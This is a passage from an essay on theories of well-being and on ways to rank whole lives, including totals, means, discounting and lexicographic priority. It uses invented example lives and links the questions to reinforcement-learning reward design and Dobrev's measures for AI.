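An unconscious patient raises the same problem. He gives no rating, which is different from rating his life 0, so the theory can't rank him against the other two. It ranks the professor, with a rating of 7, above the godfather, with a rating of 3. But if the godfather would have said 9 at fifty, the order depends on whether we use that rating, his rating at the end or some average. Treating him as the authority on his life doesn't determine which of his opinions we should use.

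Plant thinks the surveys capture something important about how well lives go, and denies only that they are the ideal measure. So someone who rejects the theory can still use the professor's 7, which may be good evidence about his pleasures or achievements.

### Objective lists

An objective list theory names several things that are good for a person even if she neither enjoys nor wants them. Hooker's list consists of pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. He counts a person as autonomous, roughly, if she has important options and chooses among them by values she has at some point thought about.

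To test whether something belongs on the list, Hooker imagines two lives that are as alike as possible except that one contains more of it. If that life seems better for the person who lives it, he looks for the best explanation. Two scientists might lead similar lives, except that one makes a significant discovery, and her life seems better. A hedonist would say that the discovery made her happier. Hooker replies that lives with more achievement often, but not always, contain more pleasure. People sometimes sacrifice pleasure and friendship to a goal that obsesses them, and some never learn what they have achieved. If the discoverer's life still seems better when we hold pleasure, friendship and the rest equal, the best explanation is that achievement is good in itself.

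This argument is the main support for a list theory, and it is only as strong as the judgement about the two lives. Critics of list theories object to this reliance on intuition. But hedonists and desire theorists, whose lists have one item instead of five, also have only their intuitions to rely on, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

People also ask what the items have in common. If they share a feature, that feature could replace the list, and if they don't, the choice of items looks arbitrary. Perfectionists answer that each item develops human nature. Other list theorists see no need for a common feature and say that friendship and knowledge each improve a life in their own way.

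A harder problem is that a list theory may count something as good for people who get nothing from it. A hermit by choice may get nothing from a friend who keeps visiting, and it seems high-handed to tell him that his life is going better than he thinks. A list theorist can accept this and reply that a high-handed theory may still be true. She can add that her theory doesn't settle how we should treat the hermit. Autonomy is on Hooker's list, and someone who believes that friends would be good for the hermit can also believe that nobody has the right to force them on him.

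The patient comes last on Hooker's list, since an unconscious man has no pleasure, makes no choices and learns nothing. The other two are difficult to compare. The godfather had more pleasure on balance, but the professor surely had more important knowledge, and the godfather lost most of his autonomy when he went to prison. The godfather may do rather well on achievement by Hurka's two tests, since building a criminal organisation is both extended and difficult.

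Hooker adds that each good has diminishing returns. A life with plenty of achievement and no friends would gain much more from one friendship than from another achievement. If people feared the godfather too much to be his friends, one real friend would have done more for him than another thousand pleasant days. Diminishing returns therefore favour lives that contain some of every good. But we still don't know how much knowledge makes up for the professor's 3,000 missing days of pleasure, and until someone supplies that figure, the list can't rank these two lives.

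### Hybrid views

Hybrid theorists accept that some things are worth more than others but deny that worthwhile things benefit a person regardless of her attitude. In Joseph Raz's particularly influential version, well-being consists in the successful, whole-hearted pursuit of worthwhile goals. On this view, friendship would not benefit the hermit, who doesn't pursue it, and success does not benefit the mathematician, whose goal is not worthwhile.

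Against Raz, Hooker argues that a man called Ajay would be slightly better off if he discovered a drink to savour before bed each night, even though the drink has nothing to do with his goals. Raz had anticipated this kind of case. He says that lying on a beach enjoying the sun does not make his life better unless he is the sort of person who makes room for such pleasures. If Raz is right, a day at a resort can improve the life of a keen mountaineer but not that of a professor who is there for a conference, even if both men enjoy it equally.

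Hooker agrees that the pleasure means more in the mountaineer's life but thinks that it adds something to both lives. He also disputes the other half of Raz's view, that a good must engage the person who has it. A woman might resent a relationship for years because she never chose it, then realise that it is the most significant thing in her life. Hooker thinks the relationship benefited her all along and would have done so even if she had never realised this. Her resentment was a separate loss. A defender of Raz could reply that the benefit began when she changed her mind, but the woman herself might say that she had been better off than she knew, which seems more natural.

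Raz's view puts the professor first, provided that proving theorems is worthwhile and that he put his heart into it. The godfather pursued his goals successfully for decades, but if they were worthless, his success adds nothing to his well-being. Setting aside whatever he did as a father or a neighbour, he might then tie with the patient. To rank these lives, we have to decide which goals are worthwhile, and desire theorists hoped to avoid that decision.

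### Whether the godfather's crimes made his own life worse

A ranking by well-being leaves out the harm the godfather did to other people, but being a bad man might also have been bad for him. Aristotle thought so. He argued that the good for any creature lies in doing well what is characteristic of it, that reasoning is characteristic of humans, and that reasoning well means living virtuously. A critic can agree that a virtuous man is a good example of a human being and still doubt that virtue is good for him. Aristotle also described virtuous and vicious people to show that nobody should envy the vicious.

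Hooker proposes testing whether something is part of well-being by asking whether we feel sorry for people who lack it. We feel sorry for people who have no friends or no pleasure, but not for people merely because they fail to live morally good lives. He tentatively concludes that, deep down, we do not believe that living morally is in itself part of well-being.

Perhaps we feel no sympathy for the godfather because we are angry with him or think he deserves to be badly off. Hooker replies that we can blame people and still feel sorry for them, as we do with ourselves and those we love. This shows that blame need not prevent sympathy, but it may still do so when the wrongdoer is a stranger who has ruined other people's lives. The test also relies on what readers feel, and an admirer of Aristotle may feel something different.

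Even if Hooker is right, the crimes can still lower the godfather's ranking indirectly. Hooker considers living a morally good life a significant achievement, and the godfather missed it. He may also have lost friends because of his crimes. Finally, Hooker's argument for including pleasure on the list is about innocent pleasure, so it does not show that the godfather gained anything by enjoying a rival's ruin.

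### Doubts about a single theory

In a 1998 book, T. M. Scanlon questioned whether we should look for a theory of well-being at all. He thought success in one's rational aims and good personal relations both make a life better. But a theory would have to explain what unites such goods and how to compare them, and he did not expect anyone to find such a theory, because too much depends on context.

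The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies to Scanlon's objection. The first is that Scanlon already treats these goods as having something in common, since he counts them as parts of well-being and not as aesthetic or moral values. The second is that people weigh such goods against each other, for instance when they are offered a highly paid job far from family and friends. But making a choice doesn't show that one option is better. Raz's lawyer might have been a clarinetist, and his choice doesn't show that one career was better than the other. Scanlon's objection is therefore still a reason to expect gaps in the ranking, though we could still say that the professor's life went better than that of a man with the same aims and friends but less success.

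Scanlon also denied that people treat their own lives as a single total, in which a larger gain later simply makes up for a loss now. He said that giving up comfort for future health feels like a sacrifice. The encyclopedia entry disputes this, reporting from personal experience that giving blood feels like a small sacrifice, but going to the dentist feels like accepting some pain to avoid more.

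Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science, argues that the right theory of well-being varies with context. A nurse who asks how a patient is doing this morning may be right to think only of pain and awareness, while the patient's biographer may be right to think of everything he never had the chance to do. If so, the nurse and the biographer can give opposite answers without contradicting each other. This explains some reversals very well. But someone comparing three whole lives has already chosen a context and still needs to know which theory suits it. If two theories suit it equally well, she still has to choose between them.

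Variabilism is the view that different theories of well-being apply to different kinds of being. Philosophers have proposed separate theories for adults and children, for humans and other animals, and for disabled and non-disabled people. Most philosophers accept the opposite view, invariabilism, that one theory covers every being whose life can go well or badly, perhaps including AI systems. A variabilist could apply hedonism to dogs and a life satisfaction theory to adults, which would solve the problem of beings who cannot judge their lives.

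One objection to variabilism is that no sharp line separates creatures that can judge their own lives from those that can't. Somewhere in our ancestry, a creature just able to judge its life would have had parents just unable to, and a completely different account of well-being would apply to the child. A variabilist can answer that other important differences also develop by degrees, and that the account of well-being that applies might change gradually too.

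A more practical difficulty for ranking lives is that two theories need not share a scale. Suppose hedonism applied to the patient and life satisfaction to the professor. The patient's balance of 0 days and the professor's rating of 7 would both measure well-being, but we could not say which was higher without a rule for converting between them. Dobrev wants to compare programs with humans, so he would need such a rule if variabilism were true of them.

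### How philosophers divide

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a late-2020 survey that asked academic philosophers a hundred questions. Of the 7,685 people invited, 1,785 (23%) completed it. The question about well-being was one of sixty assigned to a random sixth of participants, though others could choose to answer it. About 970 people answered it in total.

| View | Accept or lean towards it | Accept or lean towards it alone |
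|---|---|---|
| Objective list | 53.2% | 49.9% |
| Desire satisfaction | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| Hedonism or experientialism | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| Other | 20.1% | – |

The middle column adds up to more than 100% because people could accept several views. The survey did not list life satisfaction or a hybrid view as separate options, though thirteen people wrote in a hybrid view. The question was new in 2020, so the survey does not show whether opinion is changing.

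Respondents were mostly philosophers in the analytic tradition, and many chose to answer this question. Objective lists lead by such a wide margin that these biases probably don't fully explain it. On a separate question put to everyone, 76.9% said they would not enter the experience machine and 13.3% said they would. The refusals fit the low support for hedonism, although people may refuse for other reasons.

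Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that a majority among philosophers is evidence of the truth. Even if it were, this majority would not settle the order of the three lives, because philosophers who accept an objective list can disagree about what is on it. Aristotle's followers include virtue and Hooker leaves it out, so they could have given the same survey answer and still disagree about whether the godfather's crimes made his own life worse.

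## Adding up the moments of a life

Even people who accept the same theory of well-being could disagree about how to rank lives. Suppose we are all hedonists and know exactly how pleasant each year of each life was. We would still have to turn each life's yearly scores into one overall score, and the ranking depends on how we combine them.

The next example leaves out the patient and replaces the earlier day counts with simpler, invented scores. The professor scores 1 in each of his 70 years. The godfather scores 2 a year for 50 years, then −2 a year for 20 years in prison. A third man scores 2 a year and dies at 30.

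We can add up the scores, average them or discount them. Discounting means multiplying each score by a fixed factor once for every year that has passed, so later years count for less. With a factor of 0.95, applied from birth, a year at age 20 has 36% of the weight of the first year, and a year at age 50 has 8%.

| Life | Total | Mean | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 70 | 1 | 19.4 |
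| Godfather | 60 | 0.86 | 34.9 |
| Short life | 60 | 2 | 31.4 |

Each man comes first in one column. All three pairs show a reversal, although the facts and the criterion are the same throughout.

### Totals and the oyster

Bentham's hedonism amounts to ranking lives by their totals, so a pleasant day always adds something to a life, whenever it comes and however many others there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known case against this method. You are a soul in heaven, waiting to enter the world, and you can have either a very fulfilling human life of eighty years or the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live for as long as you like. In the original version, by the philosopher Roger Crisp, the human life is that of the composer Joseph Haydn.

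If a human year scores 1 and an oyster year 0.01, an 80-year human life totals 80, and an oyster exceeds that total after 8,000 years. If an oyster year scored lower but still above zero, the oyster would just have to live longer. Yet many people say they would choose the human life over an oyster life of any length.

Some people accept that a long enough oyster life would be better, and the encyclopedia does not treat the case as decisive. The intuition that it would not be better may also be unreliable, because nobody can picture 8,000 years, and people who try probably imagine a boredom that an oyster never feels.

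The oyster never outranks the human by mean or by discounted total. Its mean stays at 0.01, and its discounted total cannot rise above 0.2, against 19.7 for the human. But discounting ranks the oyster lower for an odd reason, which is that most of its pleasure comes late. Human pleasure that came equally late would be discounted just as heavily. If a creature lived as an oyster for 100 years and then as a fulfilled human for 80, the human years would add only about 0.12 to its discounted total.

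Mill's higher pleasures fit the intuition better, since he thought no amount of basic animal pleasure is worth as much as reading Shakespeare. But adding up fixed scores can't capture this. If an hour of Shakespeare scores s and an hour of an oyster's life has a positive score e, then more than s/e oyster hours outscore the hour of Shakespeare.

### The mean and the James Dean effect

People come close to ranking lives by their mean when they judge the lives of strangers. Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, ran three studies of how a life's ending affects how people rate it. LitCharts' study guide to Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* outlines a story of the kind they used. Jen never married and had no children. She was extremely happy all her life and died instantly and painlessly in a car crash, at 30 in one version and at 60 in another. In further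 versions she lived for five more years, which were pleasant but less so than the years before.

People who read that Jen died at 30 rated her total happiness as high as did people who read that she died at 60. Diener and colleagues also found that people rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above one with some mildly pleasant years added. They called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. They found the opposite for terrible lives, the "Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect", in which people rated a life as more desirable if it continued for some years that were only moderately bad.

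We can use invented scores to see which method these ratings resemble. Each happy year scores 2 and each mildly pleasant year scores 1. The corresponding years in the terrible life score −2 and −1.

| Change to the life | Total | Mean | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dying at 60 instead of 30, always happy | 60 to 120 | stays at 2 | no difference |
| Five mildly pleasant years after 30 happy ones | 60 to 65 | 2 to 1.86 | lower |
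| Five moderately bad years after 30 terrible ones | −60 to −65 | −2 to −1.86 | higher |

The ratings follow the mean in all three rows. But when Diener and colleagues put the moderate years in the middle of a life instead of at the end, the effect was weaker. The mean is the same wherever those years fall, so people must have given extra weight to the ending.

The answers about Jen's age were wrong as estimates of total happiness, since sixty happy years contain more happiness than thirty. But each person read about only one age, so nobody compared the two lives and concluded that thirty more happy years would add nothing.

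Ranking lives by mean well-being implies that if a surgeon had saved Jen after the crash and given her five more years, pleasant but below her average, he would have made her life worse. It also implies that a prisoner whose years all score −2 would benefit from another five at −1. These results seem less believable than the claim that a very long oyster life could be better than a human one.

Events after a person's death can even change how people rate that person's life. Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, argue that such events affect our judgement much as an ordinary ending does. A scandal after someone's death might well ruin what she worked for, so it could make her life worse on a desire theory, but it cannot have made her less happy while she was alive. If people also rate her as less happy, they are probably letting their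 judgement of the whole story affect their estimate of how she felt.

### The shape of a life

People may give endings extra weight because they care about the direction a life takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites David Velleman (1991) and Dale Dorsey (2015) for the view that an improving life is better than a declining one with the same total. Suppose the godfather has a twin who scores −2 for his first 20 years and 2 for the next 50. The twins have the same total and the same mean. Discounting from birth ranks the godfather, whose life got worse, above his twin, by 34.9 to −12.4.

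Part of what attracts us to the twin's life may already be in the yearly scores. A young man who expects things to improve has hope, and an old man who has come through hard times can enjoy looking back. To test whether shape matters in itself, we have to suppose that both lives have the same total with these feelings included.

The remaining possible explanation is the relation between the parts. The twin's hard years may have taught him what he needed to succeed, and his success may have given those years a point. If this is why his life is better, improvement does not matter in itself. A man whose life improved because he won a lottery would have the same yearly scores, but his early troubles would have contributed nothing to his later success.

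Someone who does value improvement in itself could add a bonus for it. If F is the total for the first half of a life, S the total for the second half and w the size of the bonus, the value of the life is

F + S + w(S − F) = (1 − w)F + (1 + w)S.

When w is 0.5, the second half of a life counts three times as much as the first. When w is above 1, pleasure in the first half makes the life worse, because it reduces the bonus by more than it adds to the total. Few people believe that a happy childhood harms a person merely by making the rest of her life less of an improvement, so the bonus has to be fairly small.

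### Whether single moments can go well

All these methods assume that a year can have its own score. According to the encyclopedia, Ben Bramble argued in 2018 that we should assess a person's well-being only across her whole life, and Ben Bradley responded in 2021.

Some goods do seem to have no date. Suppose the professor proved his theorem at 40 and died at 70 without convincing anyone, and mathematicians accepted the proof ten years after his death. On a desire theory, his life went better because he wanted to prove the theorem and did. It is harder to say whether he was better off in the year he finished the proof, in all the years he wanted it, or only once other people accepted it.

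But we often say that things went badly for someone in a particular year, and we seem to understand each other. Bramble's supporters could say that such remarks are about how happy or healthy she was that year, which helps determine how well her life went. A hedonist could accept this and still add up pleasures, without claiming that the godfather was well off on a particular day.

Uncertainty about which year a point of well-being belongs to has little effect on a ranking by totals, because a point for the professor's proof adds the same amount in any year of his life. It matters far more if later years are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year from birth, the point is worth 0.13 if it belongs to the year he turned 40 and 0.03 if it belongs to the year he turned 70.

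### Dobrev's mean of scores

Dobrev first subtracted the number of bad observations from the number of good ones, but in 2013 he ranked lives by the mean of their scores. A victory scored 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Most steps of a game come before anything is decided, so he left them out of the mean. In *Event-Driven Models* (2019), Dobrev kept this approach and defended it by pointing out that schools do not examine every child every day.

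If every step without a result scored 0 instead, the length of a game would affect the mean. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1. A program with three wins and one loss averages 0.5 per game. Its mean per step is 0.02 if the games took 100 steps in total and 0.01 if they took 200, so it would do better to play faster, even at some risk of losing. A program with three losses and one win would do better to prolong its games. Chess tournaments avoid this problem by counting results and ignoring the number of moves.

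The mean is therefore a sensible measure of how well a program plays. Someone who wins nine games out of ten is a better player than someone who wins sixty out of a hundred. The mean is less convincing as a measure of how much good a life contained. Suppose the patient scored 1 a year until his accident at 20 and then lived unconscious for 50 years. If the unconscious years score 0, his mean is 0.29. If they have no score, his mean is 1, and he ties with the professor.

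Dobrev also wanted any ranking of lives to meet the condition that if both halves of one life are better than the corresponding halves of another, the first life is better overall. He thought the opposite would be "bizarre", but his own method can produce it. In the table below, each half covers the same number of steps, but the scores are unevenly spread.

| Life | First half | Second half | Whole life |
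|---|---|---|---|
| A | mean 0.9 over 10 scores | mean 0.3 over 90 scores | 0.36 |
| B | mean 0.8 over 90 scores | mean 0.2 over 10 scores | 0.74 |

Life A has the higher mean in each half but the lower mean overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because most of A's scores come from the half in which both lives did badly, while most of B's come from the half in which both did well. The same could happen with two pupils' exam marks if one took most of her exams in a hard year and the other took most of hers in an easy one.

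Dobrev could meet his condition by ranking lives by their totals, since a life's total is the sum of the totals of its two halves. He could also give every step a score, so that each half had equal weight in the mean, but the length of a game would then matter again. The bonus for improvement also meets the condition if we compare halves by their totals and w is below 1.

### Discounting

In the same 2019 article, Dobrev argued that discounting makes sense for choosing actions but is a mistake when judging lives. A traveller may settle for somewhere nearer than Honolulu because the journey is so long, even though she would still prefer Honolulu. Similarly, someone making plans has reason to prefer early rewards because later ones are uncertain, and the more confident she is, the closer to 1 her discount factor should be, but her confidence does not affect how good a life was once it is over.

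A discount also needs a starting point. If we start at birth, the beginning of a life counts for much more than the end. A planner naturally starts from the present, so the starting point keeps moving. Just before Waterloo, Napoleon had reason to care about little besides the battle, though it has much less weight in his life as a whole. The choice of starting point can reverse the ranking of two lives. Discounted from birth, the godfather's life scores 34.9 and the professor's 19.4. If we count only the years after each man's fiftieth birthday and discount from there, the godfather scores −25.7 and the professor 12.8.

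Dobrev added another objection in a new 2025 version of his paper on the definition of AI. With any factor below 1, everything after some point in an infinite life makes almost no difference. With a factor of 0.95 a year and the same score every year, the first 90 years supply 99% of the value. He preferred the limit of the average score, which depends on the whole of an infinite life. But the limit has the opposite fault, because no finite part of the life can affect it. A billion years of misery followed by endless good years would have the same limit as a life that was good from the start.

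Complete patience also causes trouble in practice. Dobrev and his students wrote a chess program that looked three moves ahead and treated a win as equally good whether it took one, two or three moves. The program kept itself three moves from victory instead of checkmating its opponent. It stopped doing this once they made a win in one move worth more than a win in two.

Dobrev brought discounting back into his measure of success in 2026, in *True AI should not be a winner, but a loser*, where he calls the discount factor the AI's patience. He recommends a factor close to 1 for judging a whole life and a much lower one for choosing actions, because a program that looks far ahead has too many possible futures to examine and its predictions become less and less certain. He still distinguishes judging from planning, but no longer objects to discounting when we judge. He also says that the timing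 of a score should matter even in a finite life, and suggests giving less weight to the years in which a program is still learning. That would reduce the weight of early life, whereas discounting from birth increases it.

Saying that the factor is "close to 1" also doesn't determine the order. At 0.999 a year, the professor comes first with 67.6, followed by the godfather with 59.9 and the short life with 59.1. At 0.99, the godfather comes first with 57.0, followed by the short life with 52.1 and the professor with 50.5.

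### Infinite lives

Discounting has one clear advantage, which Dobrev acknowledged in 2019. It gives an infinite life a finite value, provided that the scores stay within fixed limits. His alternative compares longer and longer beginnings of two lives. Life A is at least as good as life B if, for every k from some length n onwards, the first k steps of A are at least as good as the first k steps of B.

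This rule can rank lives that tie under his earlier one, which used the limit of the averages. Suppose one life scores 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while another scores 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Both averages approach one half, so the lives tie under the earlier rule. Under the new rule the first life is better, because its average is higher after every odd number of steps and equal after every even number.

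Sometimes the new rule can't rank two lives that the old rule counted as equal. If one life repeats the scores 1, 0, 0, 1 for ever and another repeats 0, 1, 1, 0, both averages again approach one half. But the first life is ahead after one step, the second is ahead after three, and they keep changing places for ever, so under the new rule neither life is at least as good as the other.

### Which rankings rewards can express

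The question of whether totals are enough also arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected total of a single reward. Dobrev rejected it because a person may have several criteria at once.

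Yet his paper of 2013 contains an argument that seems to support Sutton. Dobrev claimed there that, whatever number we want to assign to a life, we can find scores whose mean is that number. To see how, let Fₖ be the value we want the life to have after k scores. The k-th score must then be

xₖ = kFₖ − (k − 1)Fₖ₋₁.

Suppose the values after the first three moments should be 5, 5 and 6. If each value is the average of the scores so far, the scores must be 5, 5 and 8. If each value is the total, the score for moment k is Fₖ − Fₖ₋₁, where Fₖ is the value after k moments, and the scores are 5, 0 and 1. The method works even for a ranking that rewards improvement.

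One drawback is that whoever issues the scores has to keep track of the whole life so far. Dobrev also disliked that the scores could jump without limit, and so restricted them to a finite set. The method also has to start with a number for each life. Dobrev assumed that every linear order of finite lives provides one. This is true if each step has only finitely many possible inputs and outputs, but it can fail if the inputs and outputs can be any real numbers.

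Many more rankings become impossible if each reward may depend only on the current step. The total is then the same whatever the order of the steps, so a good day followed by a bad one must tie with a bad day followed by a good one. Such rewards also cannot express a preference for consistency. Suppose a visitor doesn't know whether people in a country drive on the left or the right. She makes one trip in the morning and one in the evening, and we want her to drive on the same side both times. Let a and b be the rewards for driving on the left and right in the morning, and c and d the rewards for left and right in the evening. The consistent days have totals a + c and b + d, and the inconsistent ones a + d and b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so the two consistent days cannot both rank above the two inconsistent ones. The problem disappears if the evening's reward can depend on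 what she did in the morning.

David Abel and colleagues studied such limits in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. They considered tasks given as a set of acceptable policies, as an ordering of policies, or as an ordering of the paths a program can take. For each kind, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists.

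In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling and colleagues then asked exactly when Sutton's hypothesis holds. They found that preferences, over gambles as well as certain outcomes, must meet the four standard conditions for maximising expected value, which include completeness and transitivity, and one further condition about time. Roughly, adding the same first step to two possible futures may only multiply the difference in value between them by a factor fixed for that step. The visitor's preferences break this condition because an evening on the left is better than one on the right after a morning on the left, but worse after a morning on the right.

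Mill's view of Shakespeare and the oyster conflicts with continuity, another of the four conditions. Continuity requires that if one life is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and the third is exactly as good as the second. Alexander (2020) argues more generally in *The Archimedean trap* that real numbers cannot accurately measure values of this kind, where no amount of one good adds up to another. Since traditional reinforcement learning uses real numbers as rewards, he concludes that it will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence.

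Real numbers can still put lives in Mill's order. If a life contains S whole hours of Shakespeare and n hours of oyster pleasure, we can give it the value S + n/(n + 1). The second term is always below 1, so one hour of Shakespeare outweighs any amount of oyster pleasure. But these values can misrank gambles. A 1% chance of an hour of Shakespeare, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 0.01, while a million certain hours as an oyster are worth almost 1. Someone who thinks that no amount of oyster pleasure can equal the Shakespeare might well prefer the gamble.

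## Combining several criteria into one ranking

Mill's ranking always puts Shakespeare ahead of animal pleasure. Most people who care about more than one thing would give up some of one for enough of another, so they need a different rule for combining criteria. The three lives are a hard test for any such rule because Dobrev's two criteria rank them in opposite orders. In the first set of invented figures, the patient has 3,000 net days (resort days minus mine days) and no money, the professor has 30 net days and $2 million, and the godfather has −1,980 net days and $50 million.

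### Dominance

Dominance, as before, leaves all three pairs unranked, because whichever man has more net days always has less money.

In 2019 Dobrev adopted a similar rule for two people, one of whom has more wealth and the other more children. If wealth and children are equally important, he argued, one life is better only if it is ahead on both. This rule leaves some pairs of lives unranked, which he accepted because he required a ranking to be reflexive and transitive but not complete.

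A good reason to rely on dominance is that we may not know how much wealth is worth as much as a child. The view that wealth and children matter equally seems to be the wrong reason. Suppose Anna has $1.01 million and one child, while Maria has $1 million and four children. Someone who holds that view would probably put Maria's life ahead, but the rule leaves the two unranked.

The gaps multiply as we add criteria. If n criteria are unrelated and never produce ties, the chance that they all agree about a given pair is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is one in two for two criteria and one in sixteen for five. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, points out that even buying a product can involve many criteria, since its price, safety, beauty and reliability may all matter. With 24 criteria, the number he uses as an example, the chance of agreement is about one in eight million. Real criteria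 agree more often than this because many are related; rich people tend to live longer, for instance.

### Strict priority

Under strict priority, we rank lives by the most important criterion and use the next one only to break ties. Economists call this a lexicographic ranking because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

No two of the three men tie on either criterion, so strict priority gives the same order as the first criterion alone. The patient leads if net days come first, despite the godfather's $50 million, and the godfather leads if money comes first, despite his years in the mine.

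Dobrev recommends strict priority for a self-driving car that should cause few deaths and few delays: compare policies by deaths, and by delays only if the deaths are equal. Human drivers trade one against the other, since they hurry when they are late and accept a higher risk of killing someone. A programmer could do the same by pricing deaths and delays in money and choosing the cheapest policy, but Dobrev advises against this because he expects people would condemn her as inhuman for putting a price on life.

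His argument is about how people would react, and it doesn't show that avoiding a tiny risk of death is worth any delay. Under strict priority, a car that never leaves the garage ranks above a car that kills one person in a billion journeys, because it kills nobody, even though its passengers never arrive.

The 2013 paper allows any number of priority levels. Dobrev's example is that it is important not to be late for school, but infinitely more important not to die in a car accident. The program receives separate scores for each level and averages the scores within each level. It then compares two lives on the highest level, moving down a level only if they tie. Dobrev thought a single level would be enough for most practical work.

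Strict priority is less extreme if the first criterion is coarse enough to produce ties. In another of Dobrev's examples, a person wants the highest profit possible without going to prison. If we rank the men first by whether they went to prison, the patient and the professor tie ahead of the godfather, and money then puts the professor first.

Ignoring small differences to create ties can make the ranking circular. This can happen if we treat lives less than 10 net days apart as tied and rank them by money instead.

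| Life | Net days | Money |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $3 million |
| B | 6 | $2 million |
| C | 12 | $1 million |

A beats B and B beats C on money, but C beats A on net days. Sorting lives into fixed bands of net days, such as 0 to 9 and 10 to 19, avoids this cycle. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, proves that strict priority gives a complete and transitive ranking if each criterion gives one on its own, as a criterion with fixed bands does. But the difference between 9 and 10 days then outweighs any amount of money, while the difference between 0 and 9 days matters only if the lives also tie on money.

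### Turning a ranking into a number

A program is easier to build if each life has a single number, and Dobrev showed how one score can imitate two levels of priority. Ordinary results score 0 or 1, and the value of a life is the mean of its scores. When something of the highest importance goes well, the score for that step rises by twice the number of scores so far, including that one, and every later score rises by 2. Suppose the ordinary scores are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the important success comes at the fourth step. The scores become 1, 0, 1, 8, 3, with a mean of 2.6. Any life with such a success has a mean of at least 2, which is above the maximum of 1 for a life without one. This method has the same drawbacks as Dobrev's general method for finding scores.

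Dobrev assumes that a linear order of finite lives always provides a number for each life. This holds for any complete and transitive ranking of countably many lives. A set is countable if we can put its members in a list, even an endless one, that eventually reaches each of them. If each step of a life has only finitely many possible inputs and outputs, there are finitely many lives of each length, so we can list all finite lives in order of length.

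Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, outlines a proof that takes the lives on the list one at a time. Suppose we rank by net days and the professor is first on the list. We give him 0. The patient ranks above him and gets 1, and the godfather ranks below him and gets −1. A banker with 500 net days falls between the professor and the patient, so she gets ½. If the next life falls between hers and the patient's, it gets ¾. A life that ties with an earlier one gets the same number. Because there is always another number between any two, we can add each new life without changing the numbers we have already assigned.

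Giving each life a score that matches its rank may be impossible if there are too many possible lives to list. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no such scores exist when one criterion has strict priority over another and both can take any real value. The same problem arises if we rank lives by their exact length, and rank lives of the same length by whether the person ever fell in love. At each length, a life with love needs a higher score than a life without it, which leaves an interval between the two scores. Intervals for different lengths cannot overlap, because every longer life must score higher than every shorter one. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so each length would have a fraction of its own. But the possible lengths are uncountable, so there aren't enough fractions, which are countable, for all of them.

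The ranking is complete, transitive and easy to describe. According to Zheng's *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences*, strict priority has a numerical representation exactly when every criterion except the last takes countably many values. (This assumes that the last criterion can take at least two values, since otherwise it breaks no ties.) Dobrev's car meets this condition because its average number of deaths per journey is always a fraction, so it takes countably many values, and its delays come last, so they may take any real value. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, so Debreu's problem does not arise for the lives that a program records.

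More generally, a complete and transitive ranking has a numerical representation if and only if there is a countable set of marker lives such that, whenever one life is better than another, at least one marker lies between them or ties with one of them. Mandler argues that having a numerical representation is a poor test of whether a ranking is simple. Debreu's example needs only a short list of criteria in order of priority. Even yes-or-no criteria can make many distinctions, since three of them, applied in order, can sort lives into eight ranks.

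A ranking with gaps cannot have a numerical representation of this kind, because one of any two numbers is always at least as large as the other. Ranking lives by dominance in wealth and children leaves such gaps, so this example of Dobrev's is a better objection to Sutton's single reward than his example of the car. The car's two criteria can be combined into one number, as long as nobody ranks gambles by the average of that number.

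### Weighting

If we are willing to trade net days for money, we can multiply each life's score on each criterion by a weight and add the weighted scores. Days and dollars have no common unit, so we first rescale each criterion to give the worst of the three lives a score of 0 and the best a score of 1.

| Life | Net days, rescaled | Money, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1 | 0 |
| Professor | 0.40 | 0.04 |
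| Godfather | 0 | 1 |

The professor gets 0.40 for net days because he is 2,010 days ahead of the godfather, out of a range of 4,980. If w is the weight on money, between 0 and 1, then

value = (1 − w) × net days + w × money.

The patient's value is 1 − w, the godfather's is w, and the professor's is about 0.40 − 0.36w. The weight w also sets a price for each extra day in a resort or each day fewer in the mine. When w is 0.5, the full range of 4,980 days is worth as much as $50 million, or about $10,000 a day.

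| Weight on money | Price of a day | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | Above $23,900 | Patient, professor, godfather |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | $10,000 to $23,900 | Patient, godfather, professor |
| 0.50 to 0.94 | $670 to $10,000 | Godfather, patient, professor |
| Above 0.94 | Below $670 | Godfather, professor, patient |

Weighting the criteria ranks all three pairs, but the order depends on the weight. The patient comes first when the weight is below 0.5, and the godfather when it is above 0.5. The professor never comes first, because a man who is in the middle on both criteria can do so only if his two rescaled scores add up to more than 1, and the professor's add up to 0.44.

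Yet the professor's low score for money depends on counting every dollar equally. Most people think the first million improves a life more than the fiftieth. One way to allow for this is to replace each fortune with log₁₀(1 + its size in thousands of dollars), so that multiplying a large fortune by ten adds about 1. The professor then has 3.30 and the godfather 4.70, so the professor's rescaled score for money rises from 0.04 to 0.70. His two scores now add up to 1.11, and he leads whenever w is between about 0.46 and 0.58, a range that includes equal weights.

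The scale therefore matters as well as the weight. Agreeing that money has diminishing returns doesn't settle which scale to use. If we use the square root of each fortune, the professor gets 0.20 for money, his scores add up to 0.60, and he never leads.

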